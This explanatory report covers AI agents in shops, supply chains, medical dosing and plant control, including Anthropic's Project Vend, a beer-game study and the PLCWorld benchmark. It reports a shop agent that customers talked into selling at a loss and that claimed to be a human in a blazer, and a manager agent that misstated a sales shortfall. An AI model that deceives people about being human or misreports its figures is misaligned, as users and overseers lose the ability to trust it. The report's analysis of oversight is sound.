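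The AI agent lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell products at a loss, especially tungsten cubes. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Phase two used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes better results, with few loss-making weeks by the end. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and check prices on suppliers' websites. Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes to be a requirement that Claudius look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Claudius still had no payment interface, so that a person would check each purchase.

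Anthropic also added a second agent to manage Claudius and stop it giving goods away. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager turned down just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which lost revenue in another way. In one message that Anthropic reprinted, the manager gave its shortfall against a $15,000 sales target as $12,287.25, but its own figures give $12,350.80.

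The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to sign. The second layer of approval didn't catch the mistake, and another employee had to tell the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic then handed the setups from both phases to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who also found ways to get free goods. Customers deliberately caused many of these failures, and a depot ordering boxes from a regular supplier would meet fewer such people. One small shop also could not show a difficulty that arises in supply chains, where each firm's orders become the next firm's demand.

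### The bullwhip effect

Small changes in what customers buy, at the downstream end of a supply chain, can grow into large swings in orders upstream, towards the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect, after the way a flick of the wrist becomes a large movement at the end of a whip.

The bullwhip effect can happen even when everyone follows a sensible rule. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi, 2000) analyses a simple version, and Long and colleagues build on its model. Suppose a shop forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. Deliveries take L weeks (the lead time), so the shop aims to have L weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order, plus a fixed safety stock. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in that target.

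When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out. The forecast changes by the difference between those two weeks divided by p, and the target changes by L times that amount. This gives:

order = (1 + L/p) × newest week's demand − (L/p) × demand in the week that drops out

If the lead time is two weeks and the shop forecasts from a five-week average of demand, it orders 1.4 times the latest week's demand minus 0.4 times the demand from five weeks earlier. If sales rise from 100 to 110 for a single week, it orders 114. Five weeks later, the 110 drops out of the average and the shop orders 96.

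Variance is the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the two terms contribute separately:

variance of orders / variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In the example, the formula gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. This is a minimum, because the ratio can only rise if the shop also adjusts its safety stock as sales become more or less variable. The ratio increases with a longer lead time and decreases when the shop averages sales over more weeks.

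Suppose that the shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory, and that all four use this rule and see only the orders they receive. If each stage multiplied the variance by 2.12, the variance of the factory's production orders would be about 20 times that of customer demand. The full calculation gives about 38 times, because a shop's orders are not independent from week to week. A high order is followed by a low one exactly when the high one drops out of the wholesaler's average. The typical swing is the square root of the variance, so the factory's production orders swing about six times as much as customer demand, even though nobody in the chain has panicked or made an arithmetic error.

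### Language models in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom simulation of such a chain, with a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order. Unsold stock and orders not filled on time both cost the player money. Players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers buy 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) describes how stocks and unfilled orders usually start to swing within a few rounds, with the swings growing along the chain.

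Long and colleagues replaced all four players with language-model agents and ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, citing earlier studies in which students and experienced managers performed about equally well.

Without help, older models roughly doubled the students' costs, and two of those tested, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Newer models had lower costs than the students, by 33% for GPT-5 mini and 77% for Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. With shared demand data and spending limits, the best setup cut costs by 80%. These comparisons are approximate, since the 33% and 77% figures imply different average costs for the students. A company would also want to know how the agents compare with its existing ordering software, which should be harder to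 beat than a class of students.

Results differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The table gives costs in the game's units. The variation column gives the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) as a percentage of the average.

| Setup | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
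| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences came from the agents. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and one odd order changes the stock and unfilled orders that affect every later decision. In their runs, orders varied little at the retailer and a great deal at the factory, and the variation grew over the weeks. The variation remained even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week.

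The researchers also tried asking the model for 10 and then 100 answers for each order and taking the most common one, but this did not help. They conclude that the main problem is a poor ordering policy, which overreacts to unfilled orders or fails to count goods already on the way, so asking again produces the same mistake.

Limiting what an agent could spend worked better. In the main comparison, a cap at twice total customer demand cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. Elsewhere the paper reports a saving of only 3% for Qwen, so the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick saved 25% and 41%. The cap also has to suit the market. The researchers knew total demand in advance, but a company that set its cap too low would run out of stock during a genuine surge in demand.

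The largest improvement came from training Qwen on simulated supply chains with reinforcement learning, the method behind the Yokkaichi controller. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well order more steadily. A buyer should still ask for the worst run as well as the average, because the system could perform worse than average in the buyer's own warehouse.

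### Whether sharing data calms the swings

Sharing sales data helps in the simple model. If all four stages see what customers buy, and each sets its target for all the stock between itself and the customer, the factory plans for the total lead time of eight weeks. The formula then gives 1 + 16/5 + 128/25, or about 9.3, compared with 38 without sharing. The typical swing at the factory falls from about six times that of customer demand to about three times. It doesn't fall further because every stage still reacts to a changing forecast over a long lead time.

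The agents in the beer game also benefited when a central program told them all what customers had bought that week. Costs fell by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Five weeks of history with an analysis of the ups and downs cut costs by 69% for the older GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone. Details of stock and deliveries, which usually help people, often made the bullwhip effect worse.

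Sharing sales data cannot remove variation that the agents themselves cause. Their orders varied even in the test with constant customer demand. Companies that connect their ordering agents therefore need both shared sales figures and limits on unusual orders.

### Many firms with the same model

Having many customers normally gives a supplier some protection from ordering errors, because some customers order too much while others order too little. Suppose 100 firms buy from one factory, and each firm's weekly order is typically wrong by 10 units. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel and the total is typically wrong by 100 units. If every firm makes the same error, the total is wrong by 1,000 units. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two firms' errors, the total is typically wrong by about 330 units.

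Firms that use the same model may make some of the same errors. A hundred answers from one model did not correct its ordering mistakes, and Anthropic's manager agent overlooked much of what its shopkeeper agent did. Competing firms would give their agents different data, instructions and spending limits, which should make their errors less alike, but neither experiment measured by how much.

Using the same model at every stage can also help. Long and colleagues got their best results by training one model on the experience of all four stages and using a copy at each. When they trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no extra training. Joint training needs cost data from the whole chain, which separate companies may be unwilling to share. Without that data, a supplier can at least watch for weeks when many customers raise their orders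 together but retail sales have hardly changed.

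## What AI already does in patient monitoring

Mistakes in medicine can do harm much faster than mistakes in ordering stock. An insulin overdose can leave someone unconscious within hours, yet insulin dosing is the clearest example of medical software acting without anyone's approval. Randomised trials support letting software dose insulin this way, but they provide little evidence about the AI agents that companies now offer for other kinds of care.

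Medical systems differ in who acts on their output. An automated insulin pump acts by itself, but a warning score on a hospital ward has no effect until a nurse or doctor responds. Some language-model agents pass on a dose that a fixed program has calculated, while one in Utah renews prescriptions with nobody checking each decision.

### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar). People with type 1 diabetes make almost none of it, and people with type 2 respond to it poorly, so many of them have to take it as a drug. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages organs over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, low glucose that can lead to confusion, seizures or death. The usual goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

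An automated system repeats a cycle like this one every few minutes. The numbers are assumptions, and commercial products use more elaborate calculations.

1. A sensor under the skin reads 190 mg/dL. It measures the fluid between cells, which lags behind the blood by several minutes.
2. The algorithm projects the recent trend and predicts 220 mg/dL in half an hour.
3. The target is 120, so glucose has to fall by 100. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50, which makes two units. Earlier doses still have 1.2 units left to act, so the person needs another 0.8.
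4. A dose limit allows only 0.3 units per cycle. If the prediction had been too low, the program would have stopped the insulin altogether.
5. The pump delivers 0.3 units, and the next sensor reading starts the cycle again.
6. If the sensor signal drops out, the pump goes back to a steady rate that a clinician set in advance, and an alarm tells the wearer to take over.

The subtraction in step 3 works like the ordering agent's allowance for boxes already on their way, but a pump that omits it can cause hypoglycaemia an hour or two later. The limit in step 4 is also very important because a pump that carries only insulin cannot reverse a dose.

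Many of these algorithms are closer to the control software of a chemical plant than to an LLM. Most products are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still has to enter meal information into the pump.

In trials, automated insulin delivery clearly improves glucose control. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pools ten randomised trials with 786 adults. Automated delivery increased the share of time they spent in the normal glucose range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. Young children with type 1 diabetes also benefit. The review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues with 102 children under six, in which automation added about three hours a day in that range.

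Rare harms are harder to measure. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month trial of older pump models at 32 centres. Among people whose average glucose was already fairly well controlled, the pumps cut the time below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day. The rate of severe hypoglycaemia with the pumps was 1.82 per 100 patient-years, but only 129 people had them, for half a year each, so that rate corresponds to roughly one event. Companies and regulators have to keep counting such events after a product goes on sale, and manufacturers have recalled some glucose sensors and pump apps.

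*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a Cambridge trial of 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. They spent 20 days on a fully closed-loop system, which delivered insulin without requiring them to enter their meals, and 20 days on their conventional treatment. Their blood glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the closed loop, compared with 37.7% on conventional treatment, but this still left them out of range for nearly half the time.

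One person in the Cambridge trial had severe hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. The event still counts against the system as a whole, though not against the algorithm's dosing, because pump wearers depend on the fallback whenever the automation stops. An evaluation of such a device should cover how many hours it spends in fallback mode and what happens to people during those hours.

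Regulators now treat this kind of dosing as an established product type. The FDA, the US drug and device regulator, cleared the first automated dosing for type 2 diabetes after reviewing a 13-week study of 289 adults. It also has a separate class for dosing algorithms that work with other companies' pumps, and Indian Pharma Post's *Diabeloop bags FDA nod for DBLG2* (2026) reports that a new product joined that class in January 2026.

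### Scores that warn ward staff

Hospital patients often show signs of trouble for hours before a cardiac arrest or an emergency move to intensive care. An early warning score combines these signs into one number or colour so staff can act sooner. Older scores use measurements such as pulse and blood pressure.

CONCERN, a machine-learning model from Columbia University and its partners, uses nurses' behaviour instead. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to record more observations and write more notes than hospital policy requires. The model uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours, updates the estimate every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. It triggers no alarm or automatic action, so staff must decide whether to act.

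*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the score in four hospitals for a year each. The researchers randomly assigned half of 74 hospital units to see the icon and half to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths in the units with the icon and 265 in the others. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the icon. The death rates were 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch converts into one death avoided for every 250 patients.

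Staff who saw the icon also made more unexpected transfers to intensive care (505 against 377). This probably means they acted earlier, but it complicates the count of deaths. The analysis stopped at each patient's first event, so a patient who died after moving to intensive care counted as a transfer, not a death. At the usual-care rates, the units with the icon would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. They had 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths, so the extra transfers alone could not account for the whole difference in deaths. A later analysis by the same team, listed on Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, also found lower mortality among transferred patients whose units had the score.

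*Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025, and the researchers issued a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a corrected figure, with hospital stays about 4% shorter with the score, compared with 11.2% in the preprint. It still describes the risk of death as lower but doesn't give the size of the reduction, so anyone relying on the 35.6% figure should check it against the correction.

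CONCERN also depends on the nurses it might seem to replace. If a hospital cut their rounds because software was monitoring the patients, they would record less, and the score would lose the information it is calculated from.

Other scores have weaker support. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of ward surveillance and used six in their main comparison of deaths. They left CONCERN out of that comparison because it included intensive care as well as ordinary wards. With predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm. Continuous monitoring of vital signs looked better, with an odds ratio of 0.70, but its interval also included no effect. In one of the trials, staff moved patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the AI display, which made the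 comparison unreliable.

Yin and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction may not help if staff already know that the patient is getting worse, or if nobody is responsible for responding.

A score can also perform worse in a new hospital than its supplier's figures suggest. The best-known case is a score from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score did poorly in an outside evaluation in 2021 (Patient Safety Solutions, "EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short", July 2021). A hospital can guard against this by testing a score on its own patients first. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation checked the predictions of its own deterioration model throughout 2024 before the model went live in May 2025.

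Epic's newer product for general deterioration, the Epic Deterioration Index, has had better results. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% at 11 hospitals where the index alerted rapid response teams. Unless the hospitals assigned the alerts at random, other changes in care could explain some of that fall. More randomised evidence should come from South Korea, where Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have published the plan for a trial in several hospitals, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

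### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a hospital uses a score to check 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) are getting worse. Assume the score has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it catches 80% of the patients who are deteriorating, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it correctly doesn't flag 95% of the patients who are stable.

The score raises an alarm for 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients and misses four. It also raises false alarms for 49 of the 980 stable patients (5%). Since 49 of the 65 alarms are false, about three in four automatic responses would go to patients who did not need them.

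The result depends heavily on how rare the problem is and on small differences in specificity:

| Patients getting worse | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 2% | 99.9% | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 95% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A supplier's "accuracy" figure doesn't show any of this. If 2% of patients are getting worse, a system that never raises an alarm would be 98% accurate.

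Whether 49 false alarms are acceptable depends on the response. If a nurse checks the patient, each one takes a few minutes, though staff learn to ignore the alarm if there are too many. If a machine started a drug, 49 people would receive a treatment they did not need, which might harm some of them.

A second test with the same sensitivity and specificity could reduce false alarms by rechecking the 65 patients with an alarm. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would confirm about 13 true alarms and only two or three false ones. But the two tests together would miss seven of the 20 deteriorating patients instead of four. Real tests that use the same vital signs would share some errors, so the second test would remove fewer false alarms.

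### Language-model agents for patients

*Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) reviews AI systems that plan and use tools in health care. These systems show promise in diagnosis, patient communication and office work, but most of the evidence comes from technical tests and early demonstrations. Few studies have followed them in routine care.

The clearest authorised example is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and it launched publicly on 25 June 2026 (HLTH, 2026). The company calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model.

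The language model does not choose the dose. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the system works as follows:

1. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the glucose targets. The clinician also sets out what the patient should do if glucose goes too high or too low.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice, by text or by hand. A connected glucose meter can also send readings.
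3. A separate program applies the clinician's rule and calculates the dose.
4. The app gives the patient the instruction, and the patient takes the insulin.

The clinician therefore approves the plan and its limits, but not each dose. The law firm Steptoe describes the dosing program as locked-down and deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc may later make certain changes under a plan the FDA has already accepted, but all of them must keep the dosing deterministic. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) classifies the product as a drug dose calculator.

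This design prevents one serious error, the language model inventing a dose, but the software can still get a spoken number wrong. If it transcribes "one hundred and eighteen" as "one hundred and eighty", the program will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. The maximum dose limits the damage, but it would not catch a smaller mistake that keeps the dose within the permitted range.

There is also less evidence for UpDoc than for insulin pumps. The FDA summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" because the clearance rests on similarity to an earlier dosing product, software documentation and usability tests. Digital Health Insights cites a 2023 trial in which patients reached their best insulin dose faster and had better glucose control than patients under standard care. The trial predates the company, so it tested a forerunner of the product on sale.

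Studies of AI that recommends insulin doses to clinicians point to the same conclusion. AJMC (2026) describes a six-month randomised trial in which recommendations from AI and from physicians gave comparable glucose results. Clinicians accepted up to 97% of the AI's suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the suggestions were good or busy clinicians approved them without much thought. AJMC also mentions an analysis of several studies in which researchers reduced physicians' oversight step by step while using automatic safeguards to detect problems.

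In January 2026, Utah began a 12-month pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for 192 common drugs. A physician oversees the first 250 renewals, and after that nobody reviews individual decisions, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. The system cannot start a patient on a new drug, so a clinician must still write the first prescription.

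Even if the physician found no errors in the 250 renewals, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 80. Renewals are also riskier than they look. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a critique of the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, points out that people's health changes. A drug that suited someone last year may be wrong after a new diagnosis, and a patient asking for more of it may not mention the diagnosis. Gerke also notes that the tool does not appear to have gone through FDA review. On the other hand, people who forget to renew a blood pressure drug and run out are also at risk, and the pilot may reduce that risk.

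The most ambitious plans concern heart disease. The US health research agency ARPA-H has awarded contracts for agents that could adjust patients' medication, appointments, diet and exercise without a cardiologist's oversight. According to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*, the developers have 24 months to submit their agents for FDA authorisation. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, will first run them in shadow mode, where staff compare the agents' proposals with actual care but nobody acts on them. It also plans randomised trials.

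Stanford University is building a second AI system to supervise these agents. It will filter out unusual recommendations, check the rest against fixed rules and pass them to an auditing agent. The fixed rules may be the most valuable part, because an auditing agent could share the blind spots of the agents it checks, as the manager agent in Anthropic's shop did.

### Delivery robots and sensors at home

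Hospital delivery robots carry meals, linen and samples through corridors. They resemble warehouse robots, but their routes are harder because they meet visitors, trolleys and patients who cannot step aside quickly. The medical risk comes mostly from what they carry. A late meal matters little, but a lost blood sample can delay a diagnosis, so staff need to know when a delivery has failed.

Motion sensors, door sensors and fall detectors in older people's homes usually alert a relative or a call centre. False alarms are a bigger problem here because falls are rare on any given day. Suppose that 1,000 homes have a total of two falls a day, that the sensors catch nine in ten, and that each home has one false alarm every 50 days. The call centre would get about two true alarms and 20 false ones a day. At that rate, it is sensible to phone the home first rather than send an ambulance automatically.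 The absence of an alarm does not prove that someone is well, because the sensor's battery may be flat.

### Why narrow closed loops earned autonomy

An insulin pump gets a new glucose reading within minutes. If it has given too little insulin, the next readings will show that. An agent that renews a prescription may never receive data showing that the drug harmed the patient. An agent that adjusts heart medication has to wait days or weeks for the effect, and some measurements can improve while others worsen. For example, a higher dose of a diuretic may relieve a patient's swelling but strain the kidneys.

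The pump is also restricted to giving more or less insulin, up to a limit, just as the learned controller in Yokkaichi can move only two valves. A general agent that can change drugs, book appointments and advise on diet can combine those actions in ways that no trial has covered.

Automated systems also need a fallback for when they can't handle a situation. An insulin pump can return to a preset rate, and its wearer is always there to notice symptoms and eat some sugar. A general medical agent has to fall back on a clinician, and the shortage of clinicians is the main reason for wanting the agent. A health system that plans to save staff time with an agent still has to pay for enough people to handle the cases the agent hands back.

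Proving that a narrow control loop works also takes fewer patients. A glucose sensor that reads every five minutes produces 288 measurements a day for each wearer, so a trial with a few dozen people can show better glucose control. The CONCERN trial needed tens of thousands of hospital stays to study deaths. A general agent would need large trials for each important outcome, and perhaps new ones after a major model change.

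Agents could still gain more autonomy gradually, as insulin pumps did. Early automated pumps only stopped insulin when glucose was low, later ones adjusted the background rate, and some now give correction doses too. A heart-failure agent could start the same way, with one drug, one reliable home measurement and dose limits that a cardiologist has set.

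## How an agent's error becomes a physical event

A reader can ignore a wrong sentence that an LLM writes in a chat, but a conveyor that is working properly may carry out a wrong command from an LLM and leave a crate on the floor.

An agent's error can become a physical event in at least six ways. The table illustrates them using the parcel depot, where an agent sets the speed of a conveyor.

| Route | What goes wrong | In the parcel depot |
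|---|---|---|
| A false picture of the plant | The data differ from the real equipment | A worn sensor reads low, so the belt runs too fast |
| A wrong plan or value | The data are right but the decision is wrong | The agent speeds up the belt when the packers are the bottleneck |
| A command taken for a completed action | The agent moves on before the equipment has finished | Crates reach a diverter that is still turning |
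| A correct action at the wrong time | The command fits an earlier state of the plant | A restart arrives after a worker has reached into the machine |
| An error that spreads | Other agents reuse the mistake, or an update copies it to many machines | Every belt gets the same faulty update overnight |
| Action outside the assigned task | The agent uses systems that nobody asked it to use | The agent stops a neighbouring line to free its packers |

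Few general agents have had authority over equipment, so the physical cases below show how errors in conventional technology turn into harm. They involve glucose sensors, an insulin pump's phone app and warehouse robots, not agents. The evidence about language models comes from a simulation and from laboratory tests that went wrong.

### A false picture of the plant

Suppose the speed sensor on the depot's conveyor gradually wears out and begins to read 10% low. The setpoint is 0.4 metres per second. The PLC speeds up the motor until the sensor reads 0.4, but the belt is then moving at 0.44. The operator's screen and the text that the agent receives both show 0.4. The closed loop hides the fault because the PLC corrects the reading and has no other measurement of the belt's speed.

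In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they were giving falsely low readings. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* puts this in the most serious class of recall. People who trusted the readings might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT* lists 736 serious injuries and the same seven deaths as of mid-November. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reports that the fault affected about 3 million sensors, and that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States.

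The recall notice describes decisions that people make, but an automated pump could make the same mistake. If a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL and the sensor reports 70, a pump that follows the cycle in the previous section will stop the insulin. Glucose then rises further, and the pump keeps the insulin off for as long as the sensor reads low.

A false picture usually becomes apparent when two independent measurements disagree. The FDA notice tells patients to check with a separate blood glucose meter if the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms. In the depot, counting the crates that pass a camera each minute would reveal the faster belt. An agent that receives only the speed reading cannot make this comparison, however capable its model is.

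If a sensor loses its connection and the supervisory software keeps showing the last value, the process looks steady to the agent. Real measurements nearly always vary a little, so if a reading stays identical to the last decimal for an hour, someone should inspect the sensor in person.

Training can also leave a controller with an inaccurate model of the plant before it is deployed. In *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) warn that a robotic arm that works flawlessly in simulation may misjudge its grip in a real factory. The paper surveys possible hazards, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

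### A wrong plan or value

An agent can have accurate data and still choose a bad value. Plausible bad values are often harder to catch than extreme ones, such as a belt speed of 4 metres per second, which a fixed limit (covered in the next section) would reject.

The depot planned to clear a backlog by speeding up the belt from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second. If the crates travel 3 metres apart, the belt delivers six crates a minute at the old speed and eight at the new one. If the packers can empty only six a minute, two extra crates arrive every minute, and a table with room for ten is full after five minutes.

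No equipment has failed. The new speed is within the range the depot's manager allowed, and the PLC holds it precisely. The agent's measure of progress even improves, because fewer crates are waiting to get on to the belt and the agent doesn't count those now waiting at the other end.

The mistake shows up in a measure of the final result, here parcels packed per minute, which stays at six. It is easier to spot if the agent must record a prediction with every command, such as "eight parcels a minute within five minutes". An ordinary program can then compare the prediction with the result and call somebody if they differ. Without a prediction, a person reading the log the next day sees only a sensible command that the equipment carried out.

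### A command taken for a completed action

Software often returns a message such as "OK" when it receives a command. For a database, that may mean the work is done, but for a machine it may only mean that the command arrived. The machine could be in manual mode, jammed or still moving.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, illustrate this with a gripper that has to pick up a workpiece:

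1. The program tells the gripper to close.
2. It waits for a fixed time.
3. It tells the lift to rise.

A program can issue commands in the right order and still fail because of timing. If the gripper closes more slowly than usual, the lift rises without the workpiece. In one of the easy PLCWorld tasks, a gripper takes between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds to close. A program that waited 0.15 seconds would succeed whenever the gripper took 0.12 seconds but fail whenever it took 0.18.

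This kind of error can go unnoticed in a trial and appear months later. New grippers may all close within 0.12 seconds, so the program works every time. When the pads wear or the air pressure drops, the grippers close more slowly, and the same program starts to leave parts behind.

A better program waits for a sensor to confirm that the gripper is holding the part, and it stops and raises an alarm if the confirmation doesn't arrive within a time limit. An agent that sends commands one at a time needs the same sensor check and time limit. The sign of trouble is a mismatch between the recorded commands and the recorded measurements. For example, the log contains "lift the part" and "place the part", but no sensor registered a part in the gripper.

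### How six models did in simulated plants

PLCWorld, by Kim and colleagues, is a benchmark that tests control programs written by language models. Earlier benchmarks mostly checked the program, but PLCWorld also simulates the equipment. In every PLC cycle, the program reads simulated sensors and sends commands, and the simulated machines move in response and produce the next readings. The program therefore has to cope with physical delays, such as a slow gripper.

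Half of the 100 tasks concern the motion of machinery, such as stopping a hoist without letting its hook sway, and half concern the handling of materials. The researchers invented the tasks but based them on 2,201 project files and on manuals and drawings from real equipment. Four practitioners with at least five years' experience reviewed all the tasks, and the researchers revised 18 in response.

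The difficulty of a task depends on how its parts affect one another. An easy task involves one basic function, such as gripping a product. A medium task combines several functions in one job. In a hard task, independent jobs share equipment or space, as when two orders need the same shuttle.

Each task runs under several conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, which gives 473 cases. Six models each wrote three programs for every task, so each model has 1,419 results, which the table gives as percentages. The last column covers programs that passed a first check of their format and their input and output signals, and shows how many of their cases then failed the task, broke a safety rule or did both.

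| Model | Easy cases succeeded | Medium cases succeeded | Hard cases succeeded | Failed or broke a safety rule after passing the first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 24.5 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5 | 82.6 | 13.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9 | 68.7 | 19.2 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 3.1 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5 | 50.8 | 1.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 87.7 |

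All six models did far worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, and their ranking changed. A buyer who tried only easy tasks would choose Gemini 3.8 Flash, which succeeded in barely half as many hard cases as GPT-5.5. Gemini's figure in the last column also overstates its performance, because only 82% of its cases passed the first check, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's 37% is 520 of 1,393 cases. In 289 of them the program failed the task without breaking a safety rule, in 215 it failed and broke a rule, and in 16 it completed the task but broke a rule. Those 16 would look like successes to anyone who checked only whether the part had arrived. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the motion cases that ran and 32% of the material-handling cases.

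Across all the models and methods in the study, 2,429 of the failed cases had missed a completion deadline. Only 45 of those succeeded when the researchers doubled the time allowed, so slow programs were not the main cause of the failures. The researchers had also warned every model in its instructions that sending a command does not prove that the physical action has finished.

PLCWorld gave the models one attempt at each program, with no tools, no results from the simulator and no chance to revise. An engineer would normally let an assistant run its program, read the errors and try again, which should raise the scores. Models newer than GPT-5.5 have also come out since. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out contact forces and bending, so real equipment could have additional problems, such as a part slipping out of a closed gripper. Nobody has compared the simulation with measurements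 from physical equipment. The researchers' own programs succeeded in all 473 cases, so the tasks are possible, but the study has no scores from engineers working under the same restrictions.

The benchmark tests programs that a model writes in one go, not an agent running a plant. An agent that reads the sensors between steps is more likely to notice the missing workpiece. But the hard tasks, in which several jobs compete for the same machines, resemble the work companies want agents to do, so the drop from 84% to 24.5% is a reason to test agents on that kind of work.

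### A program that passed its own checks

Kim and colleagues also tried four workflows that add checks and repairs to GPT-5.5. Overall success ranged from 53% to 63%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 alone in a matched run. Even a proper compiler accepted many faulty programs, as Kersting and Benndorf had warned. In one workflow, an industrial compiler accepted programs for 452 cases, but 179 of those failed or broke a safety rule.

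In one failure, a check completely missed a mistake in a program that controlled a gripper. The gripper was holding a workpiece and had to release it onto a receiver. Signal X22 turned on when the receiver had the workpiece, but the program treated it as a sign that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. The signal couldn't turn on until the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed closed in all three test conditions.

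The workflow, adapted from a system called Agents4PLC, also generated formal checks, which are statements that a program must satisfy in every possible state. The checks contained the same misreading. One required X22 to be on whenever the gripper opened before the job was complete. The program met this requirement, and the verification tool correctly reported that it had passed.

The checks had no model of the equipment. They allowed X22 to turn on at any time, so they could not show that only an open gripper could turn it on. The simulated plant exposed the problem at once. The error resembles the onion contract in Anthropic's shop, where the manager agent approved the shopkeeper agent's mistake.

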